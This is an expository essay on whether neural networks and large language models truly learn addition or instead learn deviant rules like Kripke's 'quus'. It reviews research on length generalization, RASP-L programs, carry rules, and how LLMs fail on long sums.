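The network for decimal addition was trained on 225 examples. These were all 100 sums of one-digit numbers, 100 sums of numbers with one digit repeated three times, such as 777 + 444, and 25 others of up to three digits. It made no errors in tests of up to 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory. A sum of that length takes about 12 million moves. The version for binary numbers learned from 20 examples and made no errors up to 3,850 digits.

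The tests at the longest lengths were small but well chosen. They included ten random sums and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, because the repeated-digit pairs had proved hardest. Random sums alone can miss failures. The best versions of an earlier network, the Neural GPU, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits and added random 2,000-digit numbers correctly, but all of them failed on much shorter numbers with very regular digits. In a random 2,000-digit binary sum, the longest carry chain usually covers only about ten columns, so a network that can carry across only a limited number of columns could pass a random test.

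Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, obtained a similar result for multiplication. Wei arranged the products of the individual binary digits in a grid. As in Wei's million-digit adder, the network repeats one local update until nothing changes. The multiplication network has 321 weights and rounds every result to a whole number. It learned from numbers of two to six digits and made no errors in tests of up to 4,096 digits.

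Wei also trained five other networks, including transformers, on the same grids. All of them learned to predict a single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei concludes that they could not repeat the update stably. But the test changed the grid size as well as the number of updates. Attention spreads its weight over every cell, so a network that uses it may get even the first update wrong on a larger grid, as the models of Anil and colleagues did with long strings. In either case, perfect accuracy on single steps in short problems does not show that a network can carry out the procedure on long ones.

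### Proofs and tested lengths

Fan and colleagues write that a model which generalizes to every length has truly learned the correct algorithm. No experiment can test every length, so the results so far only show how models behave up to the longest length tested. A guarantee for all lengths has to come from a proof about the model's design or weights.

The known proofs for transformers that write out their steps have built-in limits. The proof in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* assumes that no string of n tokens occurs twice, because the network finds its place by matching such strings. When n = 5, the number 7,777,777 breaks this assumption, and for any n, every sufficiently long number does, because there are only 10ⁿ different strings of n digits. The proof by Cho and colleagues covers numbers of any chosen length, but longer numbers require more values to represent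 each token.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove more generally that for any Turing machine and any number of steps fixed in advance, some transformer can simulate the machine for that many steps by writing them out. The transformer's depth and width grow only with the logarithm of this limit, so the limit can be enormous, but each transformer has one. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one proof that an ordinary transformer of fixed size can simulate every Turing machine without such a limit. The construction in that proof takes exponentially more steps, and its numerical precision must grow with the length of the calculation.

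These theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and Brösamle and Eckstein warn that training may not find them. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search. Models that kept the whole record of the search failed once the record grew beyond a certain length, while models of the same size that regularly replaced it with a summary solved very hard puzzles. Turing programs have a similar advantage, since each step contains everything the next one needs.

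A finite check can sometimes show that a network is correct on infinitely many inputs, and Wei's design allows such a check. Each update depends only on a three-by-three block of cells. If the updates are right, no cell holds a number above 3, and a special value marks the edge of the grid. Each of the nine cells therefore has five possible values, which makes fewer than two million possible blocks, and a computer could check the network's response to every one. If all the responses were right, the network would multiply numbers of any length correctly, given a large enough grid and enough time. Wei reports weaker evidence, from tests on 50 random pairs at each tested length above 16 digits.

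The agent that moves from cell to cell is harder to check. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* notes that no general procedure can decide whether two such agents always behave alike, because this is as hard as deciding whether two Turing machines are equivalent. A proof for a particular agent may still be possible, but it would have to show, among other things, that small errors in the agent's internal values never grow large enough to change a move, however many moves it makes.

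### The regress of steps

When someone claims to have learned a method, the sceptic replies that the method has deviant readings too. The same reply applies to a scratchpad. Suppose that the training sums have at most 50 digits. The written steps fit both the rule "always carry as usual" and the rule "carry as usual for 50 steps, then always write a carry of 0". *Differentiable Exact Learning* describes spurious adders that reproduce an expert's traces, which shows that the objection is more than a verbal trick.

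The designer could also write out a rule for applying the steps, perhaps as an instruction to find the marked digit, move one place to the left and start a new line. But the network would have to learn to follow that instruction from a finite set of examples too. If applying a rule always required a further rule, no learner could begin, so a learner must be able to apply some rules without one.

In practice the regress ends in a mechanism. The design of Wei's network fixes which cells it reads for each update, and an ordinary program repeats the update until nothing changes, so the network needs no rule for where the neighbouring cells are or when to continue. Training has to supply only the update. A transformer with a scratchpad has to learn much more, because it also has to find the next digit, copy the rest of the line and stop at the right time. A looped transformer has the repetition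 built in, but it still has to find the digits and, in some versions, determine when to stop.

This difference explains much of the evidence. Researchers have found that networks generalize to thousands of digits when the design moves them from one column to the next or lets them move only one cell at a time. A network that has to locate its own position in a growing text usually stays accurate up to two or three times the training length, or longer if the designer adds position information. A transformer that fails in this way may still compute every case of the column step correctly. That supports the view that it can add but fails to locate the right digits, though only for networks whose written steps show that they compute the cases correctly.

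When the designer builds in the repetition, it is less clear how much credit the network deserves. Barman and colleagues hold that examples alone do not supply recursion, and Wei's network does not refute them, because its designer supplied the recursion. Its success shows that a few short examples can teach the part that repeats. A person's ability to add may be similar. She learned the digit sums from examples, but she usually moves to the next column without consulting a rule about how to move.

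A mechanism ends the regress only when we use it to explain how the network works. A proof that Wei's design multiplies correctly at every length would rule out nultiplication for the design, but not for the machine that runs it, because the machine's memory is limited.

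## Why training favours one continuation of the examples over another

The design of Wei's network leaves training only one small rule to learn. Ordinary transformers are far less constrained, and the same short sums fit addition, truncated addition and countless other functions. A network's inductive bias is whatever makes it continue its examples in one way rather than another. This bias can come from the architecture, the format of the data or the training method.

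A common idea is that training favours the simplest function that fits the examples. Addition seems simpler than quus to a person, because the definition of quus has an extra line. But truncated addition is simpler than addition if simplicity is measured by how many digits the function depends on. The dispute is therefore about what counts as simple for a particular network, and whether simplicity in that sense determines what the network has learned.

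### A programming language for transformers

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, measure simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L. This language is a restricted version of RASP, whose operations match those of a transformer. One kind of line in RASP-L changes every token in the same way. Another kind works like attention. For each token, it selects the earlier tokens that meet some condition and combines their values. Each line needs at most one layer of a transformer.

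RASP-L has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions in the string or move to the next or previous one, but it may not do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. Zhou and colleagues excluded this because position vectors that support such arithmetic for 20 tokens probably won't support it for 50.

The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and no shorter program fits the training examples but fails elsewhere. It is based on a simple model in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. The conjecture itself is only about behaviour, so it does not imply that the trained weights resemble the program.

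Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on seven tasks. They found short programs for counting from one number to another, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. Networks generalized on all four. Those trained to count on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. The researchers found no short programs for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and networks failed to generalize on all three. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once the inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

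### Why ordinary addition is hard to program

The school method takes about ten lines in an everyday programming language, but those lines break several rules of RASP-L. The program halves the length of the input to find where the second number starts. It then loops through the columns from right to left and uses a counter to pick out the two digits of each column. RASP-L allows neither the halving nor the loop. It also cannot work from right to left, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

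Index hints and reversed answers remove these obstacles. With both, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. To find the digits of column a, the program looks up each earlier a and reads the next token, which even simple transformers learn to do reliably. It then works out the carry from the digits of the previous column. Here 4 + 7 is 11, so column a receives a carry and its answer digit is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

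When the model gets hints but writes the answer in the usual order, a program for addition still exists. It is much longer, because it has to work out where the carry chains end before it writes the first digit.

The layout therefore affects which function is simpler. With hints and reversed answers, addition has a shorter program than a function like quus, which needs the whole addition program plus a test for when to depart from it. In the ordinary layout, there may be no RASP-L program that adds correctly at every length. Zhou and colleagues showed that RASP-L does not allow the natural program, but they did not prove that no other would work. If none would, every program that fits the training sums gets some other sums wrong, and the shortest of them computes a quus-like function, however simple addition seems to a person.

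### Fifty-digit sums with long carries

Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks for each maximum length of training number and tested them on 50-digit numbers. Some test sums were random, and others had the longest possible carry chain, as 381 + 619 = 1000 does for three digits. With index hints, networks generalized well to random sums whether they wrote the answer's digits in the usual order or in reverse. On sums with the longest chains, most networks that reversed the answer were perfect once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits, while those that used the usual order did not generalize at all.

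Random test sums cannot show this difference because they rarely contain long carry chains. Random training sums rarely contain them either, so a program that follows carries through only a few columns fits nearly all the training data. With digits in the usual order, that program is probably also shorter than one that follows carries all the way. One would expect it to succeed on random 50-digit sums and fail on long carries, as the networks did, but the scores alone do not show which function the networks computed.

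The researchers then changed the training sums. They first chose the length of the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then picked numbers that produced it. Networks trained on these sums generalized to the longest chains even with answers in the usual order. The architecture and layout were the same as before, so the new examples caused the improvement, presumably by ruling out the shorter program.

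The conjecture also helps explain why writing out intermediate steps improves accuracy only on some tasks. For parity, a scratchpad with index hints turns a loop into a series of simple steps, and every network trained on up to 40 digits had perfect accuracy on 50 digits. For finding the most frequent symbol, the steps that Zhou and colleagues tried need a longer program than the task itself, and they lowered accuracy.

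### Inputs that never varied

Another experiment in the same paper resembles the one that produced truncated addition but had the opposite result. A network received 20 binary digits and had to say whether all of them were 1. In training, the last five digits were always 1, so the examples fit both a function that checks all 20 digits and one that ignores the last five. In tests with a 0 among the last five digits, the network answered correctly every time.

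A rival theory of simplicity holds that networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. Such a polynomial never uses an input that did not vary in training, so the theory wrongly predicts that the transformer will ignore the last five digits. In RASP-L, one line is enough to search the whole string for a 0, and ignoring the last five digits would take extra code. Zhou and colleagues say the result is specific to transformers and that a plain feed-forward network behaves differently.

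A likely reason Xu and colleagues' networks ignored the thousands digit is that a digit in a sum matters only together with the other digits of its column, and the networks could learn each column separately. A 0, by contrast, means the same wherever it stands among the 20 digits. Neither experiment supports a general rule that networks ignore, or use, inputs that never varied.

Program length is also an imperfect guide to learning. Finding the shortest program for a set of examples is probably intractable, so Zhou and colleagues cannot say in advance how varied the training data must be or how far a network will generalize. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* suggests that a large network with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until training finds one worth improving, so even a short program may not be easy to learn. This fits the finding that networks with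 different random seeds can continue the same sums differently, which the length of the shortest program cannot explain.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* replaces the conjecture with a theorem about a related language, C-RASP. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. They can use position only to refer to tokens within a fixed distance or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every second place.

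The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks the simplest, or very nearly the simplest, transformer that has room for n tokens and gives the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the size and precision of the weights, and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target function, then once n is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length of its longest examples.

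The proof depends on the fact that only finitely many algorithms fall below a given level of complexity. Each wrong one gives a wrong output at some length, so once the examples are long enough, the learner has rejected them all and only correct ones remain. A quus-like function can still fit the examples if it departs from the target only on much longer inputs, but it is then too complex for the learner to choose.

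Addition in the ordinary layout falls outside the theorem because it includes copying. Adding 0 to a number copies it, with no carrying. The theorem covers only functions for which the information passed from the first half of a string to the second is at most proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. Doubling the length of a binary number doubles the information needed to copy it but raises this limit by only a fixed amount. A transformer must therefore become more and more complex to add longer and longer numbers. The paper also proves that for any function the theorem doesn't cover, the learner will fail repeatedly if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs.

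Like the copying experiments, this supports the view that failing networks lose track of digits, but it does not show that they have learned the column step.

The researchers trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In one set of tasks, the transformers had to predict which symbols could come next in strings from 17 formal languages. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer inputs only on the 13 languages that have programs.

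The theorem does not cover ordinary training. The idealized learner sees every input up to a given length and finds a solution that is almost as simple as possible, while a real network sees only a sample and adjusts its weights step by step. Ordinary training also lacks the complexity penalty, though the paper argues that the usual random initial weights have a partly similar effect. The theorem applies to transformers with absolute position encodings or no position encodings, and it does not establish how long the examples must be before generalization begins.

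C-RASP also assumes a fixed set of tokens, but index hints require more letters as numbers get longer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, that drops this assumption and has a similar guarantee.

### Longer examples or more examples

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate how long the examples must be for a narrower class of transformers, those with fixed numerical precision and no position encoding. They prove that if two such networks agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. C depends on the size and precision of the networks and on the number of different tokens.

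The proof represents the comparison between the two networks as a machine with finitely many states, which can never return to a state it has left. If the networks disagree at all, they must first do so before the machine runs out of new states. Two networks of this kind can therefore differ only on long inputs, but the first difference must appear on inputs no longer than C.

Real training uses a sample of strings, so Henry and colleagues also work out how the number of examples trades off against their length. For N random strings of up to K tokens, with high probability,

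error rate on longer strings ≤ B / (N × a(K))

B grows with the complexity of the networks. a(K) represents the chance that a string is long enough to reveal everything that matters. It is the probability of at least C successes in K independent attempts, where each attempt succeeds with probability 1 divided by the number of different tokens.

Suppose there are two tokens and C is 10. With strings of 10 tokens, a(K) is 1/1024, but with strings of 20 tokens it is about 0.59. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Lengthening the strings further can reduce that number by at most another factor of 1.7. With strings shorter than 10 tokens, a(K) is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee.

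Henry and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained ordinary transformers on tasks such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet had occurred. More complex targets required longer strings and more of them, but the size of the network mattered relatively little. The theory gives no realistic figures for particular networks, because its constants are too large.

The bounds also don't apply directly to addition, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot store a first number of unlimited length. No network in this class can therefore add at every length in the ordinary layout. The bounds may still help explain why longer training numbers can help more than additional short ones, as happened for the networks with index hints and FIRE.

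### Symmetries that fix the longer cases

Lewis and colleagues leave training aside and ask what condition would make short examples determine all longer ones. Their condition, filter equivariance, applies to functions that turn one list into another. A function is filter equivariant if removing certain values from a list before applying the function gives the same result as removing them afterwards. Reversing a list has this property. Removing the 2 from [1, 2, 3] and then reversing the list gives [3, 1], and so does reversing the list and then removing the 2.

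Suppose we also know that the function treats all values alike, so that replacing values in the input makes the same replacements in the output. Then a single example, [2, 3] becoming [3, 2], determines the whole function. The function must reverse every list of two different values. For [1, 2, 3], the output must become [3, 2] when we remove the 1, [3, 1] when we remove the 2, and [2, 1] when we remove the 3. Only [3, 2, 1] meets all three requirements, and the same method works for longer lists.

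The condition excludes quus-like versions of reversal, such as a function that reverses lists of up to 20 items and leaves longer lists unchanged. If we remove one item from a list of 21 and then apply the function, it reverses the remaining 20. If we apply the function first and then remove the item, the remaining 20 stay in their original order.

Lewis and colleagues do not claim to have solved the philosophical problem, and they accept that the sceptic could challenge the symmetries too. He could ask why the function should keep its symmetry on lists longer than any in the examples. Column addition also does not meet their condition, because carries can make a digit of the answer depend on neighbouring columns.

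### Other ways to carry

Addition has symmetries of its own. It is associative, so (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). Quaddition is not associative. If we quadd 30 and 30 and then quadd 1 to the result, we get 5, because 60 is over the limit. If we quadd 30 and 1 first and then quadd the result to 30, we get 61.

*A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) uses associativity to study different ways of carrying. In base 3, for example, one can carry a 2 where the usual method carries a 1. Counting then goes 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11, which is ordinary counting with the symbols 1 and 2 exchanged. By the paper's formula, base 10 has 100 million carry rules that work for two-digit numbers, but only four of them carry the same digit whenever they carry.

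Some of these rules are associative only up to a certain length. One rule in base 4 is associative for two-digit numbers, but adding 1, 2 and 3 as three-digit numbers gives 322 or 022, depending on which two are added first. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a learner might find such a rule if it trained only on short numbers. But these rules are not strictly quus-like, because they already give unusual answers to short sums. In base 3 with a carry of 2, for example, the sum of 1 and 2 is written 20 instead of 10, so ordinary training sums would rule out that rule.

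To see which rules are easiest to learn, the researchers trained very small recurrent networks on three-digit sums in bases 3 to 5, with a separate network for each rule. The networks received the digits one column at a time, so they did not have to learn how to locate them. Those that learned rules with a single carry digit were nearly perfect on six-digit sums and still did well on ten-digit ones. Across all the rules, accuracy on six-digit sums was closely correlated with how often the rule was associative (0.887). Rules with more complicated carry tables were harder to learn. Because each network was trained on one rule, these results do not show which rule a network would learn if its examples fitted several.

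The way the researchers represented the digits also mattered. In base 5, they gave neighbouring digits similar codes, using either the usual order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Networks learned to carry 1 or 4 faster than 2 or 3 with the usual order, but learned to carry 2 or 3 faster with the other order. So the carry people use, which is 1, is easier for a network to learn only if the digit codes reflect the order in which people count.

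In a footnote, Dawes and colleagues respond to Kripke's sceptic that the right continuation follows from the axioms behind the base system. They add that stating these assumptions addresses the regress "without necessarily offering a solution to" it. This caution is justified, because a six-digit odometer, which returns to 000000 after 999999, satisfies the group axioms, including associativity. It also agrees with addition whenever the sum is below a million. Excluding it requires the further assumption that the numbers never return to zero, which no finite set of sums can establish.

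### Kripke on simplicity

In his 1982 book, Kripke considers the reply that a person meant addition because this is the simplest hypothesis about her past answers. He mentions, but does not rely on, the objection that simplicity is relative and a Martian might find quus simpler than plus. Neural networks give this objection some force, because what is easier for them to learn depends on the architecture, the layout and even how the digits are encoded.

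Kripke's main reply is that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact that they are about. If two theories about electrons fit all our observations, we may reasonably prefer the simpler one, but a being who could see electrons directly would not need to consider simplicity. The sceptic claims that even a being who knew everything about a person would find no fact that made it true that she meant plus and not quus. If he is right, the greater simplicity of one hypothesis cannot supply that fact.

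Researchers who ask which function a network computes are close to the position of Kripke's all-seeing being, because they can type in a long sum and read the answer. Simplicity is still useful for predicting that answer before training and for guessing a formula from a sample of outputs. A theory of inductive bias is meant to help with such predictions. It assumes that the examples fit many functions and tries to explain which of them the network will compute.

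Simplicity does not settle which answers are mistakes. Suppose that a bias towards addition, being a fact about the learner, makes addition the rule it follows. The bias of Xu and colleagues' network led to truncated addition, so truncated addition would be that network's rule, and all its answers to long sums would be correct.

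## How large language models fail on long sums

A large language model's training text includes schoolbooks that explain how to add in columns, as well as sums, and the model can usually generate a description of the method on request. If small networks fail because short sums fit more than one rule, a model trained on text that states the rule should do better. The dispute is whether large models fail on long sums for the same reasons as small networks.

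Outsiders cannot say where a commercial model's training range ends, because they do not know which sums were in its training text. A wrong answer to a 40-digit sum therefore does not show that the model fails beyond its training range. Researchers have looked for other signs that a model lacks the rule for addition.

### Sums in invented symbols

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on numbers of up to 20 digits. They reasoned that a model that grasps addition should do equally well with other symbols and with the two numbers swapped, and that its accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer.

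One test of the effect of symbols replaced the digits with letters. In one version, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt gave the whole rule for addition by listing all 55 sums of two symbols and explaining the column method, and it included two worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
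| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.16% | 55.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63% | 4.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.19% | 27.19% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns of digits and have not learned the rule. Their training experiments are good evidence for this, because training improved addition only in the notation used for training. After training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B reached 97.17% accuracy with digits but 0% with symbols, and after training on sums in symbols, it reached 30.66% with symbols but 0% with digits.

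The low scores in the table have another possible explanation, which is that the models follow the supplied method but often slip. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yan and colleagues also report accuracy by length. If the model gets each column right about 74% of the time, independently of the others, it should get 55% of two-digit sums right. The same rate then predicts its accuracy on longer sums:

| Digits | Measured accuracy with symbols | Predicted from independent slips |
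|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.43% | 55.4% (used to set the rate) |
| 4–6 | 24.33% | 22.9% |
| 7–9 | 9.37% | 9.4% |
| 10–12 | 3.73% | 3.9% |
| 13–16 | 1.87% | 1.4% |
| 18–20 | 0.43% | 0.4% |

The predictions, which use the middle length of each group, fit well. A model with this record is a very unreliable adder, but it does not follow one rule for short numbers and another for long ones. However, in a different experiment in the same paper, the same model scored 29.11% on the shortest sums in symbols and only 0.07% on sums of four to six digits, where independent slips would give about 5%. The paper does not explain the difference, so the evidence for slips is mixed.

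Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better with symbols. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained further on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B with digits but almost seven times as high with symbols. One would expect this if much of the difficulty lies in keeping track while carrying out an unfamiliar procedure.

### Swapped numbers and longer numbers

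For the second test, Yan and colleagues took 50,000 pairs of numbers and asked for each sum in both orders. At the setting with the least random variation, Qwen2.5-7B got the first order right and the second wrong in about 15% of pairs. Ordinary mistakes could produce this result, so it need not mean that the model is ignorant of a basic law of arithmetic. The model gets 83% of sums right, so if its errors in the two orders were independent, it would get the first right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14%, of pairs.

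Differences that persist across repeated runs are stronger evidence. The researchers ran each sum ten times at a setting with more random variation. For 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%, Llama 3.3 70B got one order right every time but failed on the other. Chance cannot explain this, and neither can quaddition or truncated addition, which both give the same answer in either order. On these pairs, the model's answer depends on how the sum is written, as it did in Shintani's small network.

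The models also failed the test of length. Many became less accurate at four to six digits, then more accurate at eight to ten. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use separate heuristics for different lengths. Bie and colleagues explain a similar pattern differently in GPT-5, which was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. Alignment errors in other models also fit this explanation. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read digits one at a time, usually shifted one by a single place.

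Accuracy can therefore rise with length because of how a model reads numbers, even if it uses the same method at every length. Grouping digits isn't necessarily harmful overall, since the models that read single digits tended to misalign numbers more often.

### A rule in the prompt

Barman and colleagues tested more directly whether having the rule is enough. Their prompt described a recursive procedure with four registers: A and B hold what remains of the two numbers, C holds the carry, and O holds the answer so far. Each step adds the last digits of A and B to the carry, puts the last digit of the result in front of O, updates C, and removes the last digits of A and B. For 95 + 17, the correct record is:

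| A | B | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Neither number has any digits left, so the last carry goes in front and the answer is 112. The models had to write down every state and then the sum. The researchers used 100 random sums at each length from 5 to 35 digits. They switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which the models reason at length before answering.

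Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Much of this decline looks like accumulated errors in individual columns. If each column is right with probability p, then p⁵ = 0.90, and the model should get p³⁵ = 0.90⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. With only 100 sums at each length, 39% is compatible with that prediction. Most of the fine-tuned models in the same paper instead lost nearly all their accuracy within a few digits of their training range.

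Slips at a constant rate do not explain Llama-3.1-70B's fall from 82% to 0%. The same calculation predicts 0.82⁷, or about 25%. Even if the model's true accuracy at five digits were only 73%, it should have got about 11 of the 100 long sums right.

The written steps also cast doubt on the simple explanation for Qwen3-32B. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had correct written steps. An appendix to the paper reports no correct executions, even under more lenient scoring, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. Either result implies that most of the correct answers did not come from following the rule as written.

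Across all lengths up to 50 digits, the model removed the last digits of A and B correctly in more than 99.9% of steps. It got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and the new answer digit right in 14.2%. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 as the new answer digit at every step, so its final state would have returned 100000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96460.

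Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the value its final recorded state would have returned. The model must therefore have found most sums some other way, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method but used a different mechanism. The calculation of slips may still describe that hidden process, but not errors in the recorded steps.

The supplied rule nevertheless seems to have helped Qwen3-32B. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked for only the sum, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. This may be because the record shortens both numbers together, which could help the model match up their digits even when it writes the wrong carry. For the other models, the rule almost never improved on the better of the two ordinary prompts.

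Yan and colleagues found that explaining the rule to a model could even make it perform worse. When the prompt included instructions for carrying and worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74.49% to an average of about 45% across three versions of the prompt. Another language model assigned these scores, so they are less certain than a count of correct sums. When Qwen2.5-7B had to explain addition in its own words before each sum, its score for carrying was 72.09%, close to its original score. Stating a rule and applying it are evidently different abilities in these models.

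### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Several studies give models the whole plan for a long task, so any failure must come from carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

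The researchers turn the formula for slips around to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step is right with probability p, the model completes a task of H steps with probability s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right should have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but with thinking turned off, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on.

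To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier part of the conversation to contain different numbers of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more likely models were to make another. Larger models were just as susceptible to this, though they did better in long conversations without errors. A model's mistakes are therefore not independent, and its accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts even if it uses the same method throughout. This makes a steep decline weaker evidence of a different rule in a model than in a person, whose work usually improves with practice.

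Qwen3 models with thinking on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Thinking also greatly lengthened the tasks models could complete in one turn. The table gives the largest number of steps at which each model was still right at least 80% of the time, and the error rate this would imply if slips were independent.

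| Model, with thinking | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, could not complete more than six steps. The task differs slightly from adding two long numbers, because a model may add the small numbers in any order. But the result shows that a model can fail at a short procedure when it has to answer at once, and still complete a very long one when it writes out its work.

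In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) used a task whose steps must be done in a fixed order. The task was to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length code. For a short text, MD5 takes 64 rounds of arithmetic on four numbers, and each round depends on the one before. Pai and Xian gave the model gpt-oss-120b a tool for each operation. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass the four numbers along correctly through 196 calls.

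On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of them got it exactly right. If the model got 99% of calls right, only 14% of runs should succeed, so its calls must have been more reliable than that. This count excludes another 71 runs that never produced a code, including some that the researchers stopped during development. Nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls.

The most common new error in the failed runs was putting the four numbers in the wrong order for the next round. Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and took the majority answer. Together, the two copies could compute the whole code. In the overwhelming majority of failed runs, the cause was the copy that kept track of the numbers, and correcting all the arithmetic did not fix those runs. Losing one's place is therefore a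 separate fault from miscalculating, as the view that networks lose track of digits assumes.

One recurring mistake looks more like a deviant rule. In seven runs, all unsuccessful, the model went straight from round 39 to round 48. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31. A jump that starts at a fixed round resembles the switch at 57 in quus. But the model completed every round in other runs, so the jump is not part of a single function that it always computes.

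Skipped steps also occur in ordinary arithmetic. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on explicit arithmetic procedures of different lengths. Failures often involved missing answers, unfinished procedures or inconsistent intermediate values, so arithmetic errors alone may not explain the decline in accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) put the strategy for solving puzzles into the prompt and found that models needed to split long tasks into parts, though the strictest split was not the best. With the paper's own method, o4-mini solved the puzzle Checkers Jumping up to size 13, but strict splitting failed beyond size 11.

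### The leading models of 2026

The models tested in these studies of addition are no longer the leading ones. Bie and colleagues published in February 2026, but their models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are smaller and older than the leading models, and Barman and colleagues tested Qwen with its thinking mode off. There seems to be no published test of the leading models of late 2026 on sums of 50 or 100 digits, so these scores don't show the current limit.

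Recent tests of multiplication suggest that the limit has moved. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that the best models it tested got more than half of multiplications right with numbers of up to eight digits, but all failed at 15 digits. It describes adding large numbers as manageable. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each attempted seven multiplications five times each and got all 35 answers right. The largest problem multiplied two nine-digit numbers.

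Solving that largest problem by the school method takes 81 single-digit multiplications and then the addition of nine rows of numbers. A model that works this way must add reliably at that size. But the problem is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Its answer, and the answers to some of the other problems, may well appear in training text, so random numbers would make a better test.

The leading models can probably add numbers of several dozen digits almost without error when they write out their work. In 2025, GPT-5 already made few enough errors to complete more than 2,000 small additions in a row. It is unknown how long a sum the newest models could do without writing out any steps.

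The length of the numbers hardly matters when a model can use code. Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run programs, and it usually added the numbers with a short script in Python, a programming language that handles whole numbers of any practical length. Its accuracy stayed close to 100%. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not run a program or miscopied the result.

### What a call to a calculator shows

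When a model writes a program to add two 100-digit numbers, the program is evidence of which function the model has selected. The simplest program for addition works at every length. Truncated addition would need an extra instruction to drop the leading digits, and quaddition would need a test for numbers of 57 or more. Consistently writing the simplest program for numbers of any length shows, as a list of correct short sums never could, that the model has selected addition over both alternatives.

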